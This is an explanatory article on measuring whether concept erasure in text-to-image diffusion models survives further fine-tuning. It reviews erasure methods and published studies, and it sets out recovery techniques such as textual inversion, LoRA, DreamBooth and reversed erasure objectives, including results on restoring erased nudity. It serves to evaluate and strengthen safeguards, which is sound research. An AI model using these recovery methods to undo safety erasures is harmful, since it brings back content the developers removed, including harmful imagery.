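# How to measure whether concept erasure in text-to-image models survives further fine-tuning

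## What is concept erasure, and why test it by fine-tuning?

Concept erasure changes a trained text-to-image model to stop it from drawing a target concept, which may be an object such as a church, a named painter's style, a particular person or a kind of harmful picture. The model should still draw everything else as before. Erasure is a branch of machine unlearning, whose classic form removes the influence of known training examples. For a painter's style, there is no list of examples to remove, because the model learned the style from an unknown share of a very large web dataset.

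Developers turned to erasure because the other options work poorly for open models. The first Stable Diffusion, an open text-to-image model and the usual test bed in this field, came with a safety filter that anyone with the code could switch off. Its makers then trained version 2.0 on filtered data, which took 150,000 GPU-hours. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) ran 4,703 risky prompts through versions 1.4 and 2.0. They found 796 images with exposed body parts from version 1.4 and still found 417 from version 2.0.

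Erasure changes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, so it stays in place after the model is published. But anyone who downloads the weights can continue training them, and the target concept may return, either because that person wants it back or as a side effect of training for a harmless purpose. Many evaluations don't test for this. Researchers prompt the erased model for the concept and record a success if it produces a different picture.

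### From prompt to image

Stable Diffusion has three parts: a text encoder, a denoising network called the U-Net, and a decoder. The text encoder converts the prompt into a list of vectors, one per token (a word or piece of a word). The program then fills a small grid, called the latent, with random noise. The latent represents the image in compressed form. The U-Net takes in the latent, the text vectors and the current step number, and estimates the noise in the latent. The program subtracts part of that estimate from the latent and runs the U-Net again on the result. After about 50 steps, a common setting, little noise remains, and the decoder expands the latent into a full-size image.

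The U-Net acquires this ability from captioned images. During training the program adds known noise $\epsilon$ to an image's latent and adjusts the weights $\theta$ to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t)\rVert^2,$$

where $z_t$ is the noised latent at step $t$, $c$ is the caption and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's estimate.

The prompt enters the U-Net through its cross-attention layers, which *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) describes as follows. Each region of the half-finished image produces a query vector, and each text token $c_i$ produces a key $W_k c_i$ and a value $W_v c_i$. The match between a region's query and a token's key determines how much of that token's value is added to that region, so the word "church" can shape one part of the image and "lake" another.

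Other layers also carry visual content. The Gandikota and Materzyńska team compared two similar pictures of a car, only one of which had the word "car" in its prompt. Cross-attention contributed to the car only when the prompt included the word, while self-attention, which links regions of the image to each other, contributed in both cases. Editing cross-attention alone can therefore break the link between a word and its picture while leaving intact much of what the model uses to draw that picture.

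At each step, the program usually runs the U-Net twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, and amplifies the difference between the two estimates. This procedure, called classifier-free guidance, makes the image follow the prompt more closely.

Newer models such as FLUX replace the U-Net with a transformer and use flow matching, which means they learn the direction from noise to image. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) extends erasure to flow-matching models.

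### Where erasure acts

Unified Concept Editing (UCE) changes only the matrices $W_k$ and $W_v$. To erase an illustrator's style, it maps the illustrator's name onto the plain word "art". For a set $E$ of concepts to erase, each with a replacement $c_i^*$, and a set $P$ of concepts to keep, UCE solves

$$\min_W \sum_{c_i\in E}\lVert W c_i - W^{\text{old}}c_i^*\rVert^2 + \sum_{c_j\in P}\lVert W c_j - W^{\text{old}}c_j\rVert^2 .$$

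This least-squares problem has an exact formula for its answer (a closed-form edit), so UCE needs no training and takes under a minute. Gandikota and colleagues erased up to 100 artists at once with little loss of image quality, but at 500 the quality collapsed. UCE's weakness is that it depends on wording. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Receler*, observe that a model with "car" erased may still draw jeeps. *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Projection for Diffusion Models* (ICML 2026) likewise criticizes closed-form edits in general for representing a concept by a few short phrases, which lets paraphrases evade the edit.

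Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) fine-tunes the denoiser itself. It keeps a frozen copy of the original model, with weights $\theta^*$, and trains the new weights toward the target

$$\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)\;\leftarrow\;\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,t)-\eta\,\bigl[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,c,t)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,t)\bigr].$$

The term in brackets is how much the concept's name changes the noise estimate, and $\eta$ scales that change. ESD subtracts the change, where ordinary guidance would add it, and trains the result into the weights, so that the name now pushes the image away from the concept. This training requires the concept's name but no images. The ESD-x variant trains the cross-attention layers and suits styles that are named in the prompt. ESD-u trains the remaining layers and affects the concept even when the prompt doesn't mention it, but it does more damage to related concepts. For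 example, using ESD-u to erase Van Gogh also removed some of his traits from other painters' styles.

Adversarially trained erasure trains the model against attacks on the erasure. *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced AdvUnlearn, which alternates between two optimisations. The first alters the prompt until the erased model's noise estimates match those of the original model for the target. The second trains the model to erase the target for the altered prompt as well. Combining this scheme directly with ESD cut the success rate of a prompt attack from 73% to 43%, but made general image quality much worse. FID, a distance between generated and real images where lower is better, rose from 18.2 to 26.5. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a retain set, a collection of ordinary prompts on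 which the model must stay close to the original. They also got better results from training the text encoder than from training the U-Net. Training the text encoder instead leaves the U-Net unchanged, including anything it has learned about the target.

STEREO, a related method, searches for adversarial prompts before fine-tuning the model. Methods of this kind can protect well against one type of attack and poorly against another. *BARRIER* (2026) compared the two methods on erased nudity. Against AdvUnlearn, an attack on the prompt's wording succeeded in 3.4% of cases, while an attack that optimises word vectors directly succeeded in 66.3%. Against STEREO, each attack succeeded in 4.2% of cases.

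### Fine-tuning, LoRA and DreamBooth

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on a much smaller set of images. Most people do it for ordinary reasons, such as getting the model to draw their own dog, a house style or a cartoon world that it handles badly. *Unstable Unlearning* (Suriyakumar, Alur et al., 2024) points out that developers also prefer a series of small updates to the expense of training from scratch. Some companies sell fine-tuning as a service.

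DreamBooth teaches a model one subject or style from a few example images. The user pairs the images with a prompt that contains a rare token, such as "a photo of a [V] dog". The training loss combines the usual denoising error on these images with the same error on generic pictures of dogs. The second term keeps the model from making every dog look like the user's dog.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) reduces the number of values that fine-tuning has to train. It freezes a weight matrix $\theta$ of size $n \times d$ and learns an addition to it, giving the new matrix $\theta + AB$, where $A$ is $n \times r$, $B$ is $r \times d$ and $r$ is small. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix and $r = 8$, the user trains 16,000 values instead of a million. A user can combine LoRA with DreamBooth, because DreamBooth specifies the examples and the loss while LoRA specifies which values are trained.

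### Suppression and removal

Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, write the usual aim of erasure as a condition on prompts. For every prompt $c$ in some limited set $\mathcal{C}_{\text{target}}$, the probability of an image of the target should be zero:

$$p_\theta(x \in \mathcal{X}_{\text{target}} \mid c) = 0 .$$

The condition doesn't cover prompts outside the set, or the same prompts after a small change to the weights. A model can meet it and still be able to draw the target. This is suppression, as distinct from removal, in which the model loses the ability.

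*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes two mechanisms of erasure. In guidance-based avoidance, the method interferes with the prompt's guidance, so the model generates something else but keeps its underlying knowledge of the target concept. In destruction-based removal, the method makes images of the target themselves unlikely, so the model is still steered toward the target but produces something close to it instead.

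An ordinary prompt cannot distinguish these cases. As Lu and colleagues note, a diffusion model produces a coherent picture even from gibberish. If the prompt "a photo of a church" yields a meadow, the model may have lost its knowledge of churches, or it may have stopped recognising the word "church". Their measurements support this. They erased ten objects and three art styles by several methods and used classifiers to check for the target, first with plain prompts and then after textual inversion, which optimises a new word vector until the model draws the target, without changing the model's weights.

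| Method | Target appears, plain prompt (%) | Target appears, textual inversion (%) | Accuracy on unrelated concepts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 71.3 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 70.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 52.2 |

Gradient ascent here means training that directly lowers the likelihood of target images. On plain prompts, all five methods appear to work, with negligible differences between them. Under textual inversion, their results range from under 1% to 71%. The two most resistant methods also did the most harm to unrelated concepts, so part of their resistance may come from general damage. Resistance to one probe also doesn't guarantee resistance to another. When Lu and colleagues gave the STEREO model an image that the original model had denoised for 10 of 50 steps, the target appeared in 21% of the finished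 pictures.

All of these probes work on the model's inputs, whereas fine-tuning changes its weights and measures how much training the target needs before it returns. If the U-Net still represents what a church looks like and erasure has only broken the link between the word and that representation, a short run on a few pictures should restore the link. If the visual content is gone, the model has to learn churches as it would an unfamiliar object, which should take longer. For this reason, Liu and Zhang kept their fine-tuning simple, using it as a diagnostic rather than the best possible attack. Objects erased with ESD and UCE largely came back.

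However, a model that draws churches after DreamBooth training on pictures of churches may have learned them afresh, because DreamBooth is designed to teach models things they have never drawn. Liu and Zhang count a concept as not genuinely removed if a small change to the weights brings it back, but their definition sets no threshold for "small". Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023) ran a control for the same problem with textual inversion in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*. They trained two small models on handwritten digits, one of them without any examples of one digit, and found that inversion worked much worse for the missing digit. A fine-tuning test needs a similar comparison before recovery can count as evidence that the concept remained in the model after erasure.

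### Deliberate and accidental recovery

Testing whether a determined person can restore the erased concept takes a different experiment from testing whether an ordinary user will restore it by accident. The determined person has pictures of the target, chooses the training method, and can try other settings if the first run fails. Zheng and Yeh (2023) call this malicious adaptation in *IMMA*. The matching test is targeted fine-tuning, as strong as the tester can reasonably make it.

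The ordinary user has no pictures of the target and no interest in it, and may not know it was erased. *Safety Alignment Backfires* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2024) describes two such situations. In one, a company offers fine-tuning through an API and filters its customers' training data, but the training still weakens the erasure. In the other, a private user trains on harmless pictures and relies on safeguards that no longer work. The test for these cases is to fine-tune on harmless data of the kind people really use and measure how often the target appears. Even a low rate can matter here, because nobody is watching for the target.

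The same model can do well on one test and badly on the other. In Suriyakumar and colleagues' experiments, UCE held up under harmless training, and the erased concepts returned only slightly, if at all. In Liu and Zhang's experiments, it failed under DreamBooth. When a developer reports that an erased model survived fine-tuning, readers most need to know what it was fine-tuned on.

### History: the first methods and the first reports of recovery, 2023–2024

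Gandikota and colleagues introduced ESD in March 2023 and wrote that, because the method changes the model's weights, "it cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights". Other methods followed within months. Concept ablation trained the model to treat a narrow concept as a broader one ("grumpy cat" as "cat"), Forget-Me-Not reduced the attention between the image and the concept's words, and UCE appeared in August.

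By the end of 2023, Pham and colleagues had examined seven of that year's erasure methods, including ESD and UCE, and recovered erased concepts from all seven. They did this by learning new word vectors, without changing the models' weights. They suspected that the methods only filtered inputs and left the concept in the model, where other inputs could still reach it. They left out fine-tuning because they considered it a trivial way to undo erasure.

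In November 2023 Zheng and Yeh used that trivial method to show that LoRA could bring back concepts erased with ESD in a few training epochs (passes over the example images). They proposed immunisation, which means training a model before release so that later fine-tuning on a chosen concept works badly. Both of these 2023 papers concerned people who want the concept back. Suriyakumar and colleagues reported accidental return about a year later, in October 2024, and named it concept resurgence. Kim and colleagues also reported it that November.

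*Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) still uses the early methods ESD, concept ablation and UCE as baselines. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) repeats the finding that many erasure methods leave traces of the concept.

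## How is a recovery test designed?

To run a recovery test, researchers erase a concept, fine-tune the model, generate images from a set of prompts and count the images that show the concept. Each step involves choices, so two careful testers can reach opposite conclusions about the same erasure method.

### The concept and the fine-tuning data

In *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Aladawi, Alam and Karray (2026) fine-tuned erased copies of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and tested them at ten checkpoints, C0 to C9, as the number of training images grew from 50 to 500. After erasure with ESD-u, golf balls returned at C1 and Van Gogh's style at C6. After erasure with ESD-x, golf balls returned at C4, but Van Gogh's style did not return at any checkpoint, so testing only Van Gogh would have made ESD-x look durable. Aladawi and colleagues suggest that a style is spread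 across many parts of the network while an object is stored more compactly, so fewer weights have to change to restore an object. This explanation is plausible, but comparing one style with one object isn't enough to establish it.

Suriyakumar and colleagues also got very different results for different concepts. After harmless fine-tuning of ESD models, the detection rate for three erased objects rose from 19% to 99%, while the rate for the character Iron Man rose from 0% to 10%. The researchers used a different detector for each task, which may explain part of that gap.

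The source of the fine-tuning images matters, as well as whether they show the target. In *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained on 2,000 Van Gogh-style pictures generated by the original Stable Diffusion 1.4. These pictures match what the model produced before erasure, so they may restore the style more easily than photographs of real paintings. Aladawi and colleagues instead generated their training images with a different model, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, to avoid contaminating the test.

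Fine-tuning can restore an erased concept even when the training data contains no images of it. In *Towards Irreversible Machine Unlearning for Diffusion Models*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reversed several erasure methods this way, using either the retain set that the developer used during erasure or only similar data, such as synthetic images. They argue that these methods leave the weights close to their original values and never bring them to a stable optimum, so ordinary training can move them back toward those values.

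The order of the training data can also confound the results. Aladawi and colleagues began with images close in meaning to the target and moved outward, so their results can't separate the effect of more training from the effect of more distant subjects. A test of benign fine-tuning also needs a check for stray examples of the erased concept, since a folder of sports photographs may well contain golf balls. The simplest check is to run the concept detector on the training images.

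### Which weights change, and for how long

Li and colleagues applied LoRA only to the U-Net's attention layers. They trained each of six erased models for 100 steps with one image per step, so each used at most 100 of the 2,000 images. Van Gogh's style was absent from 92% of the AdvUnlearn model's images before training and 72.5% afterwards. For ESD, UCE and two other methods, the figure after training was between 1.5% and 18.5%.

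AdvUnlearn looks far more durable here, but it erases concepts by changing the text encoder, which this fine-tuning didn't update. The altered encoder may have kept sending the U-Net the wrong vectors. A second run that also trained the text encoder would show how much of the 72.5% depends on leaving the encoder frozen. Aladawi and colleagues make a related argument about ESD. Van Gogh's style returned under ESD-u but not under ESD-x, which they attribute to ESD-u editing the same layers that standard fine-tuning updates.

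When two fine-tuning runs differ in several settings, comparing them can't show which setting caused a difference in recovery. Liu and Zhang fine-tuned models in two ways. The first procedure reversed the ESD training objective, updating the attention layers for about 200 steps at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$. The second was DreamBooth on the U-Net for 500 steps at $10^{-6}$. On UCE models, chain saws came back in 43% of images under the first procedure and 98.5% under the second, while French horns came back in 99% and 81%. The procedures differed in loss, weights updated, number of steps and learning rate.

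The learning rate alone can decide the outcome, at least in language models. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025) reports that relearning almost disappeared when the rate fell from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-6}$. A developer could therefore make any defence look strong by fine-tuning at too low a rate. A partial check is to fine-tune the undefended model on a new object with the same settings. If it can't learn the object, the settings are too weak to test a defence.

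When fine-tuning stops matters as much. In Li and colleagues' experiment, their own method, CeFlune, kept Van Gogh's style out of 99% of images before fine-tuning, 6.5% after 50 steps and 0% after 100. CeFlune would have ranked above AdvUnlearn in a test at step 0 but below it at step 100. Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, avoid choosing a single stopping point by adding up the model's remaining error over the whole run, though they note that the total depends on the training algorithm. For the same reason, a step count means little unless the tester also reports the optimiser, learning rate and batch size.

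### Test prompts

Fine-tuning links images to captions, so if the test repeats a training caption, the model may reproduce a training picture, and the detector will count that as recovery. Prompts that weren't used in training show whether the model can draw the target in new settings. DreamBooth's training captions contain a rare token, and the target may appear under that token but still be missing under its ordinary name. The tester should try both and report the results separately.

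How testers select prompts also affects the score. Li and colleagues had ChatGPT write candidates, kept only those for which the original model generated the concept in all five trial images, and chose 200 of these per concept. This filter makes a missing concept easier to interpret, since the original model reliably generated it from the same prompt. However, the filter also favours easy prompts and may remove the indirect wordings most likely to get around an erasure.

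Such wordings matter because erasure often covers little more than a concept's name. Saha, Saha and colleagues measured this in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Findings of EMNLP 2025) with a benchmark called SEE. SEE uses 79 everyday objects from the MS-COCO dataset, grouped into 11 broader classes such as "vehicle" and "food". Each object appears alone and with every combination of up to three attributes (size, colour and material). This gives 64 prompts per object, from "car" to "small red wooden car", and 5,056 in all. Saha and colleagues generated four images per prompt from the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 and from models erased with six methods.

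On prompts for an erased concept and its variants, the original model generated the concept in about 93% of images, according to a CLIP classifier. The erased models still generated it in 23% to 34%. For example, a model with "bird" erased could fail to generate a bird for "a bird" but still generate one for "a red bird". Erasing a broad class worked much worse. After "vehicle" was erased, prompts for cars, buses and their variants still produced vehicles in 92% to 95% of images, compared with 96% for the original model. For nine of the eleven broad classes, no method brought the rate below 75%. For the other two, kitchen items and indoor objects, the rates were 57% to 66%.

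In SEE, Saha and colleagues prompted the erased models without fine-tuning them, so the concepts that returned show gaps in the erasure itself. A recovery test that uses subclasses, paraphrases and compositions (such as "a golf ball beside a teacup") must therefore run those prompts both before and after fine-tuning. Otherwise the tester will attribute to fine-tuning images that the erased model could already produce.

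### Seeds, checkpoints and sampling error

Two sources of randomness affect the result. The training seed determines the order of the training images and the noise added to them, so two runs of the same erasure can produce different models. The sampling seed determines the random latent from which each test image starts. Suriyakumar and colleagues repeated their measurements over three random seeds, and some results varied widely. For objects erased with SalUn, a method that retrains only the weights most relevant to the concept, they report a detection rate of 0.831 ± 0.531 before fine-tuning and 0.913 ± 0.065 afterwards. The first interval extends above the maximum possible rate of 1 and is too wide for the increase to count as evidence of recovery.

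Even for a single fixed model, a detection rate is an estimate from a limited number of images. If the true rate is $p$ and the tester generates $n$ independent images, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} .$$

At $p = 0.10$ and $n = 200$, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.09/200} \approx 0.021$, or about 2.1 percentage points. A 95% interval covers roughly two standard errors on each side, so a measured 10% is compatible with a true rate from about 6% to 14%. Halving the error takes four times as many images. With 500 images per class, as in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025), the error at the same rate falls to 1.3 points.

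The formula doesn't work when the target never appears, because it then gives an error of zero. Statisticians instead use a rule of thumb that the true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, where $n$ is the number of images. If none of 200 images shows the target, the true rate could still be about 1.5%, which may be too high for a harmful concept. The formula also assumes that the images are independent. Images from the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together, so 50 prompts with four images each provide less information than 200 prompts with one image each.

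Sampling error matters most near a cut-off. Aladawi and colleagues counted a concept as revived only if a classifier found it in at least 30% of images. With their defence, an extra training step after erasure, the classifier found Van Gogh's style in at most 28.6% of images, a result they describe as complete protection. Even with 200 test images, the standard error at that rate would be 3.2 percentage points, more than twice the 1.4-point gap to the cut-off.

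When a tester looks for the first checkpoint where the score crosses the threshold, each added checkpoint raises the risk of a crossing by chance. But with too few checkpoints, a test can miss a rapid return of the concept, like the one in CeFlune's first 50 steps. A sensible compromise is to place checkpoints close together at the start of fine-tuning and to confirm any crossing with new images.

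Testers can reduce the noise at no extra cost by giving every model the same prompts and sampling seeds, as Saha and colleagues did. Some prompts make a golf ball likely in any model, and some starting latents happen to favour a small round object. When two models share them, this luck affects both scores and partly cancels in the difference:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p_A - \hat p_B) = \operatorname{Var}(\hat p_A) + \operatorname{Var}(\hat p_B) - 2\operatorname{Cov}(\hat p_A, \hat p_B).$$

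Suppose model A draws golf balls in 20 of 200 images and model B in 30. If the models used separate prompts and seeds, the standard error of the difference is 3.3 percentage points, so chance could easily explain the five-point gap. Now suppose both models used the same 200 pairs of prompt and seed, and both drew a golf ball for 18 of them. Their results then differ on only 14 pairs, with 12 golf balls drawn by B alone and 2 by A alone. The standard error falls to 1.8 points, and the five-point gap is fairly strong evidence that B draws golf balls more often. Pairing helps less as fine-tuning changes the models, because the same prompt and seed then produce less similar images.

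### The models to compare

A full test needs five measurements. It measures the original (undefended) model and the erased (defended) model before fine-tuning, then applies the same fine-tuning to both of them and to a third model that had never learned the concept, and measures all three.

A recovery test measures how often the original and erased models draw a concept, to establish how much erasure could have removed and how much it did. In Liu and Zhang's experiments, the original model drew a recognisable cassette player in only 6.75% of images, which leaves almost no room to measure either erasure or recovery. UCE-erased models still drew golf balls in 68.5% of Liu and Zhang's images and in 80% of Aladawi and colleagues', so neither team could learn much about recovery from those models.

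Fine-tuning the original model in the same way separates the effect of the training from the effect of the erasure. Liu and Zhang found that the golf-ball rate of their UCE model fell from 68.5% to 15% after DreamBooth training meant to restore golf balls. The training may have linked golf balls to the new token and weakened their link to the old name, or it may have damaged the model more generally. If the original model's rate fell as far under the same training, the erasure would probably not be the cause, but their tables don't include that comparison.

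These four measurements can't show whether the erased model recovered what it had learned about golf balls before erasure or learned it anew from the fine-tuning pictures. The control is a model with the same architecture, trained on the same data except for the golf balls. It can generate white spheres, grass and tennis balls, as the erased model can, and lacks only what erasure was supposed to remove.

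Relearning speed can then indicate whether the erased model kept anything useful. Tran and Woo start from the familiar fact that, in transfer learning, a model that has already seen relevant data learns a related task faster, even if its initial score is no better. If the erased model draws golf balls after 20 steps and the never-learned model needs 300, the erased model had kept something useful. If both need 300, relearning speed gives no sign that the erased model kept anything. If the erased model needs 600, it is harder to teach than a model that never learned the concept, which may be what the developer wants but isn't the same as a clean removal.

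No published text-to-image study appears to have fine-tuned an erased model alongside such a control. The nearest image-model experiment is in *UNO*, where Mandal and Gottwald (2025) removed classes of images, such as one handwritten digit, from smaller image generators. They compared how quickly the unlearned models and a model retrained only on the data to be kept could relearn the missing class. On the MNIST digits, the unlearned model relearned it more slowly than the retrained one, which they take as a sign of successful unlearning. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, the unlearned model relearned it faster, which indicates that the information was still in the weights. Without the retrained model, the test would have had no baseline for distinguishing the success on MNIST from the failure on CelebA.

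The obvious reason for the gap is that a full-size control is expensive, because it requires training Stable Diffusion again. A cheaper option is to train two small text-to-image models from scratch, one with golf balls in its training data and one without, and run the whole comparison on them. Another is to teach the original model an object that is certainly missing from its training data, such as a newly designed toy, and count the training steps it takes. This count is only a rough guide, since the toy may be harder or easier to learn than a golf ball.

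### A protocol for "golf ball"

The protocol below uses ESD to erase golf balls because it removed them almost completely in experiments by Liu and Zhang and by Aladawi and colleagues. The tester collects 200 golf-ball photographs with plain captions for targeted fine-tuning. For benign fine-tuning, the tester collects 200 photographs of other subjects and checks them for stray golf balls. Each run trains LoRA matrices in the U-Net's attention layers and in the text encoder. The optimiser, learning rate and image order stay the same across models.

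There are four groups of 200 test prompts, none of which repeats a training caption:

- new sentences with the words "golf ball";
- paraphrases, such as "a small dimpled white ball on a tee";
- subclasses, such as "a yellow driving-range ball";
- compositions, such as "a golf ball beside a teacup".

Each prompt has one fixed sampling seed, shared by all models and checkpoints. In the table, "golf-ball rate" means the share of each group's images in which the concept detector finds a golf ball.

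| Model | Fine-tuned on | Checkpoints (steps) | Measurements | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | Golf balls | 0, 10, 25, 50, 100, 250, 500 | Golf-ball rate; prompt adherence on ordinary captions | Starting level, and the effect of the training itself |
| Defended | Golf balls | Same | Same, plus detection of ping-pong balls, eggs and tennis balls | Deliberate recovery, and damage to similar objects |
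| Never-learned | Golf balls | Same | Golf-ball rate; prompt adherence on ordinary captions | Speed of learning anew |
| Undefended | Other subjects | 0, 100, 250, 500, 1,000, 2,000 | Golf-ball rate; prompt adherence on ordinary captions | Normal drift under harmless training |
| Defended | Other subjects | Same as the row above | Same, plus golf balls in images from unrelated prompts | Accidental recovery |

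If the never-learned model exists only at small scale, all five rows must use that small architecture. The tester repeats every fine-tuning run with three training seeds and redoes the erasure each time. This takes about 71,000 images for the golf-ball prompts alone. Cutting each group to 50 prompts reduces the total to about 18,000 images. However, the standard error for a single group at a 10% rate then doubles to 4.2 points, which is too large to detect a small return of the concept under paraphrased prompts.

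## How do researchers decide that a concept has come back?

A recovery test produces thousands of images, so researchers usually use a classifier or vision-language model to detect whether each image shows the target concept. These concept detectors make mistakes, and two of them can rank the same erasure methods in opposite orders.

### From a detector's score to a rate

Many detectors give each image $x$ a score $s(x)$ between 0 and 1 for the target concept. The tester chooses a threshold $\tau$ and counts the images that reach it:

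$$\text{detection rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\bigl[s(x_i)\ge\tau\bigr],$$

where $n$ is the number of images and the bracketed term equals 1 if the score reaches the threshold and 0 if it doesn't. Li and colleagues report one minus this rate, which they call the erasure rate.

Suppose five images score 0.95, 0.70, 0.50, 0.30 and 0.05. The detection rate for these same images is 60% at a threshold of 0.45, 40% at 0.6 and 20% at 0.8. Lowering the threshold finds more of the images that show the concept but also flags more that don't.

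Researchers describe these errors in two ways. The first uses the false positive rate, which is the share of images without the concept that the detector flags, and the false negative rate, which is the share of images with the concept that it misses. The second uses precision, which is the share of flagged images that show the concept, and recall, which is the share of images with the concept that the detector flags. The F1 score combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$, and a perfect detector scores 1.

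### Objects

Researchers usually detect everyday objects with a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. A common choice is ResNet-50, which gives a probability for every class. The tester usually counts an image as showing the target if the target's class has the highest probability. Because there are 1,000 classes, the classifier will rarely mislabel a meadow as a golf ball.

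This rule can also give wrong results, because the classifier assigns each image exactly one of its classes, even if the image fits none of them or several. An image of a golf ball beside a teacup may therefore be classified as a cup. Counting the target as present whenever it is among the five most probable classes would catch more of these images but also produce more false positives.

Liu and Zhang used ResNet-50 to test ten ImageNet objects in Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table gives the percentage of images that ResNet-50 assigned to the target class before erasure, after erasure with ESD or UCE, and after fine-tuning with the reversed ESD objective or DreamBooth. They call this percentage accuracy, but a high value for an erased object means the erasure has failed.

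| Object | Original | ESD, erased | ESD, reversed objective | ESD, DreamBooth | UCE, erased | UCE, reversed objective | UCE, DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassette player | 6.75 | 0.00 | 9.75 | 5.00 | 0.00 | 2.75 | 9.00 |
| Chain saw | 77.25 | 0.00 | 78.25 | 54.25 | 0.00 | 43.00 | 98.50 |
| Church | 77.00 | 4.75 | 74.50 | 40.50 | 25.00 | 76.00 | 78.50 |
| English springer | 89.25 | 0.00 | 89.75 | 82.25 | 1.50 | 53.00 | 75.50 |
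| French horn | 99.75 | 0.00 | 100.00 | 76.50 | 2.50 | 99.25 | 81.00 |
| Garbage truck | 78.75 | 0.00 | 77.75 | 41.00 | 11.00 | 36.75 | 88.00 |
| Gas pump | 65.75 | 0.00 | 80.00 | 36.75 | 3.00 | 31.50 | 27.50 |
| Golf ball | 93.25 | 0.00 | 95.25 | 33.75 | 68.50 | 90.50 | 15.00 |
| Parachute | 93.00 | 0.00 | 89.75 | 80.00 | 0.85 | 50.75 | 80.00 |
| Tench (a fish) | 68.00 | 0.00 | 71.95 | 19.75 | 0.00 | 4.50 | 29.50 |
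| Average | 74.88 | 0.48 | 76.68 | 46.98 | 11.24 | 48.80 | 58.25 |

ESD cut the average from 74.88% to 0.48%. Reversing its objective raised the average to 76.68%, and DreamBooth raised it to 46.98%. UCE cut the average to 11.24%, and the same two methods raised it to 48.80% and 58.25%, respectively. The paper's text gives 59.03% instead of 48.80%, but the table's ten rows average 48.80%, so the table is right.

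Fine-tuning with the reversed ESD objective worked best for restoring concepts erased with ESD, the method it was built to undo, while DreamBooth worked better on concepts erased with UCE. Liu and Zhang timed both on restoring the cassette player, and each took under seven minutes on a single consumer graphics card.

Liu and Zhang don't state how many images they classified per object. Nearly all their percentages are multiples of 0.25, as they would be with 400 images. The two exceptions, 71.95% and 0.85%, may be typing errors. If they did use 400 images, the standard error of a single rate is at most 2.5 percentage points, so chance could easily explain the difference between 93.25% and 95.25% for golf balls, but not the large returns.

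Liu and Zhang tested five painters' styles by measuring the similarity between image and text instead of a detection rate, and the styles also came back.

### Normalised recovery

UCE left more of the target in place than ESD did, so the rates after fine-tuning don't show by themselves how much of the erasure each model lost. Normalised recovery is the share of the score lost through erasure that fine-tuning restores:

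$$\text{normalised recovery} = \frac{\text{after fine-tuning} - \text{erased}}{\text{original} - \text{erased}} .$$

It is 0 if fine-tuning restores nothing and 1 if the score returns to its original level. Applied to the averages above, it gives:

| Erasure method | Reversed objective | DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | (76.68 − 0.48) / (74.88 − 0.48) = 1.02 | (46.98 − 0.48) / (74.88 − 0.48) = 0.63 |
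| UCE | (48.80 − 11.24) / (74.88 − 11.24) = 0.59 | (58.25 − 11.24) / (74.88 − 11.24) = 0.74 |

DreamBooth added almost the same number of points to both models, 46.5 for ESD and 47.0 for UCE. UCE has the higher normalised recovery because it had removed less, so the same gain is a larger share of the loss. Readers who care about how often the object appears therefore need the raw rates as well.

The measure is unreliable when the original model rarely drew the target. For cassette players, the original rate was 6.75%, or 27 images out of a presumed 400. After training with the reversed objective, the ESD model reached 9.75%, which gives a normalised recovery of 1.44. But chance alone could put the original rate anywhere from about 4% to 9%, which would put the recovery between about 1.1 and 2.3. The original rate may also be low because ResNet-50 assigned many good pictures of cassette players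 to ImageNet's separate class for tape players.

The formula also fails when erasure hardly worked, as with golf balls under UCE. After DreamBooth, it gives (15 − 68.5) / (93.25 − 68.5) = −2.16. A negative share of a loss is meaningless, and reading it as strong resistance would be a mistake, because the erased model already drew golf balls in most images before fine-tuning.

One such object can change the summary for a whole method. For UCE after DreamBooth, normalised recovery is 0.74 when computed from the average rates, but 0.59 when computed for each of the ten objects and then averaged, mostly because of the golf ball. The median of the ten results is 0.85, and the average rates of the eight objects other than cassette players and golf balls also give 0.85. A tester can avoid this problem by setting in advance a minimum gap between the original and erased rates, and by listing the objects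 that fail it.

Fine-tuning can make a model better at drawing an object than the original model was, so a value above 1 doesn't mean that more came back than was erased. For example, the ESD model drew recognisable gas pumps in 80% of images after training with the reversed objective, compared with 65.75% for the original model.

### Faces

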